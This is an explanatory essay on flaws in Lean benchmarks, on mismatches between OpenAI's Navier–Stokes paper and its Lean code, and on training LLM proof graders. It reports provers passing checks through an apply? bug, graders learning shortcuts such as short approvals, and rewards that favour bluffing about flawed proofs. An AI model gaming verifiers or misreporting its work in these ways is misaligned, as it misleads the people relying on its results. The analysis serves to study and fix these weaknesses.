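In Lean versions before 4.20.0, an unfinished proof could pass this test. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces the problem to `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library for a theorem matching the current goal. The tactic could fill a gap with a hidden `sorry`, which Lean would normally warn about later. But a certain kind of error elsewhere in the proof could make Lean abandon the theorem before issuing that warning, and the output then contained no errors or warnings.

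At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench. One of the Putnam problems concerns an $n \times n$ grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal. The task is to show that if an $a \times b$ part of the grid contains only 1s, then $ab \le n$. The model's proof stated that $a \le n$ and $b \le n$, then used `apply?` for the required inequality, $ab \le n$.

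Vamshi and Yang looked for such proofs by listing the axioms behind every proof that compiled. A hidden `sorry` appears in that list even when the word is nowhere in the proof. On PutnamBench, with 32 attempts per problem, this check removed 4 of the small DeepSeek prover's successes under plain sampling and 11 under their tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 and 19. They don't blame the search method for the higher counts. The numbers are large for a benchmark on which another small prover in their study solved 18 to 36 problems.

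Ammanamanchi and colleagues slightly overstate the risk when they warn that provers trained by reinforcement learning will exploit any loophole that raises their reward. In other experiments, models learned a loophole only if they came across it by chance and it worked reliably. But `apply?` is an ordinary tactic that a prover might well try, and training would then reinforce it.

Proofs can bypass the kernel in other ways too. A tactic called `native_decide` settles a claim by running compiled code, so the proof also depends on Lean's compiler. Bugs in compiled code have allowed proofs of "False", from which every other statement follows. A problem file can also contain an axiom that asserts the statement to be proved, so a prover only has to cite it. Later code can also cite a problem left unfinished with `sorry` as though it were a fact. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend stating problems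 with `proof_wanted` instead, so that later code can't cite them.

The Lean community has released a stricter checker called comparator. It rejects any proof that uses axioms outside a short approved list, and it disallows risky tactics such as `native_decide`. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say it doesn't address the `apply?` bug, which operated at a deeper level than tactics. It isn't obvious why comparator would miss proofs that relied on the bug, since Vamshi and Yang caught such proofs by inspecting their axioms. Lean's developers have fixed the bug in recent versions.

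### A false equation that Lean can prove

Even with perfect software, Lean can prove that 16/64 equals 1/5:

```lean
example : (16 : ℕ) / 64 = 1 / 5 := by norm_num
```

The symbol `ℕ` makes Lean treat these as natural numbers. Dividing one natural number by another has to give a natural number, so Lean rounds down. Both sides become 0, and the tactic `norm_num`, which does arithmetic, proves that 0 = 0. If the author had typed `ℚ`, for rational numbers, the equation would be false and Lean would reject the proof.

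Lean has several conventions of this kind because its functions must return a value for every input. In the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero and taking the square root of a negative real number also give 0. These conventions are consistent, and experts know to watch for them, but someone who copies ordinary notation into Lean can change a problem's meaning without noticing.

The change can make a true statement false. One problem asks for the smallest integer $n$ such that $1/2 < n/9$. The answer is 5, since 5/9 is just over a half. In the Lean version, $1/2$ is 0, and $n/9$ is 0 until $n$ reaches 9. The smallest solution becomes 9, so no prover can show that it is 5.

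In other cases, a mistranslation makes a problem trivial. An olympiad problem in CombiBench, a collection of combinatorics problems, concerns an infinite repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is $N$. An earlier Lean version assumed that no number smaller than $N$ is a period. But shifting a sequence by 0 leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the assumption contradicts itself. Anything follows from a contradiction, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues show a proof in which a model relied on this to "solve" the problem without using the letters. CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement.

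A translation can also leave out part of the question. A 1983 IMO problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle, and then asks when equality holds. Some versions of miniF2F include only the inequality. Harmonic's version includes both parts, so provers that solve the problem in different versions may not have done the same work.

### An audit of five benchmarks

To find out how common such defects are, Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that look for risky patterns in Lean statements. For each division, for example, one program tries to prove from the problem's assumptions that the divisor isn't zero, and gives a warning if it can't. Other programs look for counterexamples or assumptions that contradict each other.

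The team ran these programs on 13 released versions of five benchmarks. They produced 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a certificate that a computer can check, such as a counterexample. These are the results for some of the versions:

| Benchmark and version | Problems | Findings | Certified defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
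| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, early Lean 4 version | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, later Lean 4 version | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

These totals don't give an error rate because the same problem can appear in several versions, one statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are false alarms. When the team checked 55 of the ProverBench warnings by hand, 42 were real.

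The certified defects also differ in seriousness. About half appear to be axioms in ProverBench, which a prover could exploit but which aren't necessarily false. Another 79 are counterexamples, which show that a statement is false. The programs must also miss some errors, because they can't detect when a sensible statement is about the wrong thing.

Defects in formal problem statements can lower or raise a prover's score. One team hand-corrected 20 problems with certified defects that had made them unprovable. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. By contrast, the provers the team tested scored lower on ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than on the original, whose statements were sometimes easier than the problems they were meant to express.

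Impossible statements lower a benchmark score and trivial ones raise it, so the two effects can partly cancel out. Suppose 5 of a benchmark's 100 problems are impossible and 5 are trivial. A perfect prover would score 95%, and a prover that could solve only the trivial problems would score 5%. The overall score might look reasonable even though ten of the problems don't measure proving ability.

The audit didn't cover PutnamBench. If Aleph's reported score of 100% there is correct, every statement in that benchmark is provable, but some could still be easier than the original problems.

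### A wrong proof that compiles

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, give a simple example of a wrong written proof that became a correct Lean proof. The theorem is that

$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$$

is never negative when $x \ge -1$. Their deliberately wrong proof claims that $p(x) = (x-1)(x+1)^2$, and that both factors are nonnegative for these values of $x$.

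Neither claim is true. At $x=0$, the polynomial equals 1, but the supposed factorisation gives −1. The factor $x-1$ is also negative whenever $x$ is below 1. The correct factorisation is

$$p(x) = (x-1)^2(x+1),$$

which does prove the theorem, since a square is never negative and $x+1$ is nonnegative when $x \ge -1$.

Bastounis and colleagues gave the incorrect proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean code that compiled. The model instead returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation. Lean accepted that proof, but this is not evidence that the original argument was valid.

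The request contained a conflict, because a faithful translation of a wrong proof shouldn't compile. Lean would have rejected the false factorisation. An automated system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it will resolve this conflict in the same way, by finding a proof that works. This is useful for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but misleading if they want to know whether the paper is right.

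Even a correct proof can change when it is translated into Lean. In another test, the written argument showed that the trace of $A^2$ (the sum of its diagonal entries) is never negative when $A$ is a symmetric matrix. It first changed coordinates to make $A$ diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean proof skipped that step and wrote the trace directly as a sum of squares. Both arguments are valid, but Lean checked only the one without the change of coordinates.

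Someone has to compare the two proofs to find the difference, as with Aristotle's repair of ChatGPT's draft on matching integers. This can be slow when the proof is long.

### Four derivatives or five?

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Another AI model took 17 hours to write the Lean version of the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* (2026). The written proof is 166 pages long, and mathematicians quoted in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found it hard to learn from. Much of the evidence that the result was right therefore came from the Lean code.

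Bastounis and colleagues compared parts of the paper with the code and found that they didn't match. One mismatch concerns a bound in Lemma 8.6. The lemma involves a smooth function $F$ of two variables that repeats in both directions and has an average of zero. An operator $N$ measures how fast a function changes in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}F$ is the zero-average function whose rate of change in that direction is $F$. The paper states that

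$$\|N^{-1}F\|_m \le C_m\|F\|_{m+4},$$

while the closest results in the Lean code give

$$\|N^{-1}F\|_m \le K_m\|F\|_{m+5}.$$

Here $\|G\|_r$ is the largest size that $G$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. With $m=0$, the paper bounds $N^{-1}F$ using derivatives of $F$ up to order four, while the Lean version needs derivatives up to order five. The Lean result is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion.

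The difference comes from the proofs. Both break $F$ into waves, each with a frequency $k$ made up of two whole numbers. Undoing $N$ can enlarge a wave by up to a constant times $1+|k|$. Every derivative of $F$ whose size is under control limits the wave by about the same factor. In the paper, the bound has $m+4$ of these factors to spend. It uses $m$ on the derivatives of the output and one on undoing $N$, which leaves three and leads to the sum

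$$\sum_k \frac{1}{(1+|k|)^3}.$$

This sum is finite in two dimensions, so the argument works. The Lean proof uses a similar sum with a fourth power, which requires one more derivative.

This calculation doesn't suggest that the paper's bound is wrong. The Lean code reaches its final theorem with the weaker bound, so the theorem doesn't need the stronger one. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere can't rely on Lean for it.

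A second mismatch, in a step about pressure, is larger. The Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's by a different argument, and the two bounds are hard to compare. The paper cites a published theorem that the Lean proof avoids by working with an easier case, perhaps because the theorem would have taken more work to formalise.

According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's German radio report *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team noticed the discrepancy only after two weeks of detailed checking. Once directed to Lemma 8.6, GPT-6 Astra pointed out the mismatch in about three and a half minutes. This suggests AI could make these comparisons much faster, although Bastounis and colleagues still had to check both proofs by hand.

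They expressly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI has confirmed the discrepancy and says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the proof that few people will read, not the more or less readable written one.

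OpenAI describes its code as a formalisation of "the results presented in" its papers. That could mean only the main theorems, in which case the mismatched lemmas don't contradict the description, but readers could easily take it to include the lemmas too.

Some people also question whether the main theorem is the right one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett (2026) reports that the proof seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". Lean can't settle this question, because the answer depends on what the people who set the problem wanted to know.

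### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They claim that this is even harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program.

Their argument starts with an imaginary textbook that contains an endless numbered list of polynomial equations. For equation number $e$, the author defines $n_e$ as the first value of $n$, counting up from 0, that makes

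$$p_e(n,x_1,\ldots,x_k)=0$$

impossible to solve, whichever natural numbers we try for the other unknowns. The author then sets $r_e = 1/(n_e+1)$ and remarks that, obviously, $(r_e+1)^2=r_e^2+2r_e+1$.

The algebra is easy, but $r_e$ may not exist. If the equation is $x_1+x_2-n=0$, then every $n$ has the solution $x_1=n$, $x_2=0$, so there is no smallest $n$ without a solution. A careless translation could still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest number in a set returns 0 when the set is empty. In Lean, $n_e$ would then be 0, $r_e$ would be 1, and the identity would become 4 = 4.

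A faithful translator therefore has to determine whether $n_e$ exists. When the equations have at least nine unknowns, deciding whether there is a solution for a single value of $n$ is as hard as the halting problem. Suppose the translator had an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every question of that kind. It could check $n=0$, then $n=1$, and so on, but this search would run forever if $n_e$ didn't exist. The theorem shows that no other way of using the oracle would work in every case either. More complicated definitions require more and more powerful oracles, without limit.

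The theorem is about the worst case over all possible texts, not the average paper. It also assumes a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct verdict that none is possible. It doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I don't know", or one that asks the author to prove that $n_e$ exists, as a careful referee would. Mathematicians who define a number as the smallest of its kind normally show that such a number exists.

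A theorem about all possible texts doesn't show how often a translator will fail on real ones. Similar results rule out a program that can decide the truth of every mathematical statement, but provers have still solved nearly all of PutnamBench. Programmers also verify many programs even though the halting problem is unsolvable in general. The limit on translation would also apply to a person who followed a fixed procedure, so it isn't specific to AI.

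It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Anyone who has found the two versions of the bound in Lemma 8.6 can easily see that one uses four derivatives and the other five. A more likely explanation is that the translating system was aiming for code that Lean would accept, and nothing forced it to follow the paper's argument.

### Measuring faithfulness

Experience with real texts is more worrying than the theorem. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Bastounis and colleagues quote experts from the Lean community who examined parts of the collection. For one book, Meta had claimed that 56% of the target statements were done, but a reviewer couldn't find one without a fatal error. Another reviewer concluded that the successful parts of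 the algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These comments cover only some of the books, but they show that Lean can accept code that falls far short of formalizing the original text.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested how well language models detect mistranslations. They asked each model about six kinds of error in 92 problems with existing expert corrections or error reports. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.2 found 91%, with 24% of its flags correct. At these rates, a model can narrow down what a person has to read but can't replace them, though newer models may do better.

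The models were best at noticing when a statement used the wrong definition or left out a condition, and much worse at noticing when the logic of a translation did not match the original. Claude scored 0.57 out of 1 for wrong definitions and 0.18 for mismatched logic, on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms.

Another approach, used by AlphaProof's developers, is to try to prove that a new translation is equivalent to a trusted one. This requires a trusted translation, and even then a proof of equivalence may not show that the two mean the same thing, because any two true theorems are logically equivalent. For example, Lean can prove that "there are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" imply each other by proving each one separately. The check is informative only if the proof of equivalence has to be short or use limited methods, so AlphaProof's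 tight limit on computation for this step should have helped.

Trying to prove a statement can also expose a bad translation. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe how Aristotle solved a weaker form of Erdős Problem 124 than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake until the system found a trivial proof. A surprisingly easy proof of a hard problem, or a disproof of something known to be true, is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

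Benchmark designers can take some precautions before anyone attempts a proof. By default, Lean can treat an undeclared name as a new variable, so a typo may change a theorem without causing an error message. Designers can turn this feature off. Ammanamanchi and colleagues also recommend recording which versions of Lean and Mathlib a benchmark uses, because definitions change over time.

Researchers still judge all these methods against expert reading. For someone who only needs to trust a theorem, that reading can be manageable even when the proof is enormous. The reader has to check the final statement and every definition it depends on, but not the proof, which the kernel checks. In a formalisation as long as Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement and those definitions should be a tiny part of the code.

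Checking that the written proof is right takes more work, because the reader has to match its steps with those in Lean. One method translates the Lean proof back into ordinary language and compares the two. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this second translation may also be unfaithful, so the method solves only part of the problem. ProofFlow, a method by Cabral and colleagues that Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite, maps which steps depend on which others and tries to preserve that structure in Lean. Keeping the steps separate makes it harder to replace a bad argument unnoticed. For the cubic, a system required to translate each step would have to state the false factorisation in Lean, where any attempt to prove it would fail.

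## Can models be trained to grade proofs written in ordinary language?

Most proofs have no final answer to compare with a key and have not been translated into Lean, so someone has to read them to find out whether they are right. A proof grader is a language model trained to do this. Given a problem and a complete written proof, it lists the faults it finds and gives the proof a score. A reliable score could serve as a training reward for proofs, much as a match with an answer key does for final answers. It would also apply to the written argument itself, whereas a Lean translation may contain a different one.

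A grader can improve a model only if it is better at recognising good proofs than the model is at writing them. Researchers call this the gap between generating and verifying. Models trained on final answers often lack this gap, even though checking a proof usually takes less work than finding one. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such models often accept proofs with obvious flaws. Even the paper's own proof-writing model, when asked to write and assess a proof in the same response, tended to claim success where a separate grader easily found mistakes.

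### How DeepSeek trained a grader

The team collected 17,503 problems that ask for proofs, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample:

- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or missing details
- 0 for a fatal error or a serious gap

A proof that cites a published result without proving it can't score 1. That may suit competitions, but it would fail most research papers.

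The grader learned from these scores by GRPO. It writes an analysis of a proof and ends with a score $s'$. If the expert's score was $s$ and the response has the right format, the reward is

$$1-|s'-s|.$$

This reward depends on the grader's score, not on the faults its analysis identifies. An expert would give 0 to the earlier proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$, because its factorisation is false. A grader that also gives 0, but only because it claims the theorem fails at $x=-1$, still earns the full reward, even though the polynomial is 0 there and the theorem holds.

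### Grading the grader

To discourage invented faults, the team had mathematicians score the analyses as well. They judged whether the faults were real and whether they justified the score. A second grader learned to predict these judgments, and its verdict became part of the first grader's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{faults}}.$$

Because the terms multiply, a right score with an imaginary fault now earns nothing if the second grader gives the analysis a 0.

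The second grader has an easier job. Finding the mistake in the cubic proof takes some thought, but anyone told that the factorisation fails at $x=0$ can check this by computing two numbers. The second grader offers less protection against faults that the first grader misses, since the first grader's list doesn't include them.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The second grader measured that quality, so the first grader may partly have learned to write analyses that the second one accepts.

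### A reward for admitting mistakes

The team next trained a model to write proofs, using the grader's score as a reward. The model also had to assess its own proof. If the grader gives the proof $s$, the model gives it $s'$, and the second grader gives the self-assessment $m$, a response in the right format earns

$$0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m.$$

These are some of the possible rewards when $m=1$:

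| Grader's score | Model's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A model that writes a hopeless proof therefore earns 0.24 for admitting it and nothing for claiming success. If it were graded against an answer key, it would earn nothing either way.

The last row shows how this can go wrong. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and the model reports it, honesty costs the model 0.24. Suppose the grader misses such a flaw with probability $q$. Claiming success then earns $q$ on average, and admitting the flaw earns $0.76q+0.24(1-q)$. Admitting it is better by

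$$0.24\,(1-2q),$$

which is positive only if the grader catches the flaw more than half the time. For flaws that the grader usually misses, the reward favours bluffing.

### Replacing the experts

As the model's proofs improved, their flaws became subtler and took experts longer to find. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the labelling:

1. The grader analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times, and a majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
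3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis contains a valid fault, the proof gets a 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the experts entirely. The team reports that its labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if every analysis misses a flaw in a proof, the procedure gives the proof a score of 1, and the next grader learns to accept it.

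### Competition results

For hard problems, the finished system writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It then revises the best proofs based on the faults it found. This continues until a proof passes all 64 checks or the system has completed 16 rounds.

Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, it scored 118 out of 120, where the best human score was 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof.

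The model may have seen solutions to the 2024 problems, which had been public for about a year. A DeepSeek model scored 86% with the same procedure on the 2025 Putnam, which took place after the paper came out, so having seen the solutions can't explain that score.

A specially trained grader may not be necessary. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system built from Google's Gemini models without further training. When experts graded solutions to 30 hard olympiad-style problems, its best run beat a system based on DeepSeekMath-V2. The Gemini models differ from DeepSeekMath-V2 in many other ways, so this doesn't show that training a grader is useless.

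### Using Lean to label ordinary proofs

Lean can provide labels that don't depend on a mathematician's opinion. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used it to label the steps of proofs written in ordinary language:

1. A model, usually Claude Sonnet 5, receives a theorem and writes a proof in which every sentence comes with a matching step in Lean. It gets no feedback from Lean, because it might then repair the very mistakes the team wants to collect.
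2. Lean checks the formal steps.
3. If a step fails, another model decides whether the mathematics is wrong or only the code. It may try to repair the code once. If every step passes, it checks that the sentences match the code.
4. Every step before the first mathematical error counts as correct. The faulty step and everything after it count as incorrect.

In the cubic proof, the sentence with the false factorisation would come with a Lean equation that can't be proved, so the "incorrect" labels would start there.

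The team started with about 17,800 theorems and ended up with 10,634 proofs, 4,264 of them incorrect. The proofs contain about 152,000 labelled steps, none of which needed a human annotator. The resulting grader reads only the ordinary-language text and doesn't use Lean.

To test the labels, the team gave copies of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the same amount of training. One was trained on LeanPRM and another on PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of human labels for individual solution steps. A third was rewarded for solving problems and got no training in grading.

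Two of the tests consist of proofs by language models. *Hard2Verify* (2025) uses leading models' answers to recent olympiad problems and counts a step as wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from one. Luong and colleagues at Google DeepMind released IMO-GradingBench in 2025. It has 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad-style problems, with expert grades from 0 to 7.

| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve | PRM800K | LeanPRM |
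|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

The tests use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench use balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a grader passes and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Guessing would score 50%, but the untrained model often gave its verdict in the wrong format, which counted as an error.

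Training that model to solve problems raised its accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but didn't improve its grading. At least in small models, learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach a model to find mistakes.

The LeanPRM grader won on four of the five tests but lost to the PRM800K grader by 8.1 points on ProcessBench. Its solutions are short, much like those in PRM800K. The benchmark also accepts a missing justification if the solution remains valid, whereas Lean rejects a true step whose justification fails. The team thinks this difference explains most of the loss, but hasn't tested it directly.

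The comparison also can't show how much of the gain comes from Lean. LeanPRM contains proofs, while PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers, so the type of text may matter as much as the labels. The practical gain is small so far. When choosing among up to 16 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, the LeanPRM grader picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the PRM800K grader and 32.4% for a random choice.

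### When Lean rejects a sound step

Lean's acceptances were much more reliable labels than its rejections. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 read a sample of proofs without seeing their labels. It disputed the label on only 1 of the 52 proofs labeled correct, but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled incorrect.

This is because a sound sentence can come with bad code. If the code applies a library theorem in slightly the wrong form, Lean rejects it even though the mathematics is correct. The team sorted the failures into ten types and removed the four that mostly reflected problems with the code. In each of the two most common remaining types, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps sound.

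Training can tolerate a lot of random noise, but this noise probably has a pattern. Some kinds of argument are harder to write in Lean than others, and a grader could learn to reject the harder ones even when they are sound.

### Rewarding each formal step

A formal checker can also provide the reward for training the model that writes the reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tests this on logic puzzles with a method called PRoSFI. The model writes each step in ordinary language, along with a structured record of the rule it uses, the premises and the conclusion. A prover checks the records. A right answer gets a reward of 1 if every step passes and 0.3 if any step fails, while a wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1.

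On the harder puzzles, a model trained on answers alone got 91.3% right, but only 22.0% of its responses combined a right answer with sound reasoning. With PRoSFI, those figures were 93.0% and 76.1%. Checking only the answers would have shown little of this improvement in reasoning.

A language model judged the soundness. The puzzles were also much easier to formalise than ordinary mathematics, because their premises already came in formal language and the prover could check most steps automatically. The records may not cover everything in the sentences. When the team asked the same small model for complete Lean proofs instead, few compiled, and those that did had little to do with the written reasoning.

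### Labels from agreement

Labels can also come from agreement among existing models. For *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected five verdicts on each proof from three models and kept the proof only if all five agreed. They then checked samples from each batch by hand and discarded the whole batch if people disagreed with the models too often. Of 30 batches, 18 survived, with an average agreement of 94.3%. These batches, together with some reference solutions, students' work and deliberately useless answers, provided 20,904 training examples. The checking took under 100 hours, and the team estimates that labelling everything by hand would have taken at least 1,200.

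Here too the reward depended only on the final verdict, and the grader initially learned shortcuts. Approving a proof takes fewer words than explaining what is wrong with it, and the usual GRPO weighting reinforced short approvals. Garbled analyses also earned rewards when they happened to end in the right verdict. Yang and colleagues adjusted the weighting and had another model cancel the reward for garbled text.

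Their largest grader judged 82.4% of 238 human-labelled proofs correctly, up from 72.5% before training. The smallest, with eight billion parameters, reached 76.8%, but it caught only about 57% of the flawed proofs. The published figures imply that it passed about 90% of the correct ones. If 5% of incoming proofs were correct, only about 10% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. DeepSeek's honesty reward also requires a grader to catch a flaw more than half the time, which this one would barely do.

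### Can repeated grading replace certainty?

A proof that passes 64 checks sounds much safer than one that passes a single check. If each check independently catches a certain flaw just 10% of the time, the chance that all 64 miss it is

$$0.9^{64}\approx 0.001,$$

or about 0.1%. Even a poor grader could then give near certainty. It would have to raise very few false alarms, though. If each check wrongly faults a sound proof 1% of the time, the proof passes all 64 only 53% of the time.

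But repeated checks by one model aren't independent. Suppose 5% of flawed proofs contain a type of mistake that the model never detects. Those proofs will pass all 64 checks, and more checks by the same model wouldn't catch them.

Search makes this more dangerous because it continues until a proof passes. If one wrong proof in a thousand has a flaw that the grader fails to detect, a search through a thousand independent wrong proofs has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. DeepSeek's results don't show this happening, but they cover only 24 problems.

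Using different models as graders helps less than one might hope, because their errors overlap. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive open models grade every proof in IMO-GradingBench, with a reference solution to each problem. Human experts had failed 659 of the proofs, giving them less than 6 out of 7. The three models passed about 183, 120 and 63 of these. All three passed the same 45 failed proofs, compared with about 3 expected if their errors had been independent.

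Some of these were close calls. Experts had given 32 of the 45 proofs a 4 or 5, scores the models weren't allowed to use. The other 13 are still several times the number expected under independence across all the failed proofs.

Requiring all three models to agree made acceptance more reliable. Experts had passed 85.5% of the proofs the models accepted unanimously, compared with 74.4% of those accepted by majority vote. But the models unanimously accepted only 77.7% of the correct proofs, compared with 91.2% by majority vote.

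*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* describes two errors that may explain why graders miss the same flaws. A grader may repeat the proof's faulty reasoning and approve it, or supply a missing argument without noting that the proof lacks it. The team found both errors in every model it tested. A capable model may be especially prone to the second, because it can fill gaps easily.

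Varying the instructions can help a model find more flaws. The team used an AI agent to search for prompts that would expose the flaws in 140 wrong proofs. A model found 137 of the flaws using twelve prompts, and 108 using the strictest one alone. One of the prompts made use of the model's habit of filling gaps by telling it to repair the proof and fail it if the repair was substantial.

The agent had developed the prompts on those same proofs, so the count of 137 is probably optimistic. The prompts also rejected many correct proofs. The team's final method therefore runs 12 checks using eight different prompts and accepts a proof if it passes at least eight of the checks. On one benchmark, this raised a small model's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

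### Twenty-six proofs that four models got wrong

LeanPRM-Bench gives a more striking example of shared errors. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its 200 proofs, counting a model as failing on a proof if it mislabelled any step. Each model failed on about 20% to 28% of the proofs. All four failed on the same 26 proofs, whereas if their errors had been independent, they would have all failed on fewer than one proof on average.

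The labels might be wrong instead. If Lean rejected a sound step because of bad code, four models that correctly accepted the step would all be marked wrong. Half of the benchmark's proofs are labeled "incorrect", and the audit suggests that many of those labels are doubtful, so wrong labels could account for most of the 26. This explanation is less likely for the proofs among the 26 that are labeled "correct", of which there are at least two.

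The audit is inconclusive because Claude Opus 5 was both the auditor and one of the four models. If it can't detect a certain kind of flaw, it will miss that flaw in the benchmark and then mark the correct label as wrong in the audit.

A version of the LeanPRM grader trained for longer labelled 8 of the 26 exactly as Lean did. That isn't independent evidence either, because the grader had learned from labels made in the same way.

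One of those eight proofs shows that both explanations can be partly right. The problem is to find, among 1,985 different numbers with no prime factor above 25, four whose product is a fourth power. There are nine primes up to 25, so recording whether each one divides a number an odd or even number of times gives $2^9=512$ possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. Step 5 of the proof keeps removing such pairs until at most 512 numbers remain.

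The benchmark labels step 5 as unjustified, but as written in words it is a standard and valid argument. The gap is in step 6, which counts the square roots of the products as though every pair had a different one. The pairs (1, 16) and (2, 8) both have the product 16, so they share the root 4. The Lean version of step 5 already counts roots instead of pairs, which may be why Lean rejected it.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, which seems to be the right place, but they lost the point. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted every step and missed the gap.

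In another of the eight, the proof stops after 19 steps without reaching its conclusion, yet all four models accepted every step. The last step only introduces a symbol, so the benchmark marks it as incorrect by convention, but a grader should still notice that the proof is unfinished. Mathematicians would have to read the 26 to find out how many are real mistakes by the models.

Human labels can be doubtful too. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 regrade 40 proofs on which the three models had disagreed with the experts, without showing it either verdict. It agreed with the experts on 22 and with the models on 18. Many of these cases depended on one technical decision, such as whether a proof may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

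### How good are the graders now?

The four commercial models did better than the small trained graders on both tests of olympiad-level proofs. These are their balanced accuracies, without reference solutions:

| Model | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% | 83.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 80.7% |

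Suppose a grader with a balanced accuracy of 85.4% is equally good at accepting correct proofs and rejecting flawed ones. If 5% of the proofs it reads are correct, fewer than a quarter of the proofs it accepts will be correct.

Proofs that are almost right are particularly hard for models to grade. *Hyperagents* (2026) reports that an automatic grader from the IMO-GradingBench team labeled 98 proofs "correct" that experts had rated only "almost" correct. After an AI system rewrote the grader, that number fell to 70.

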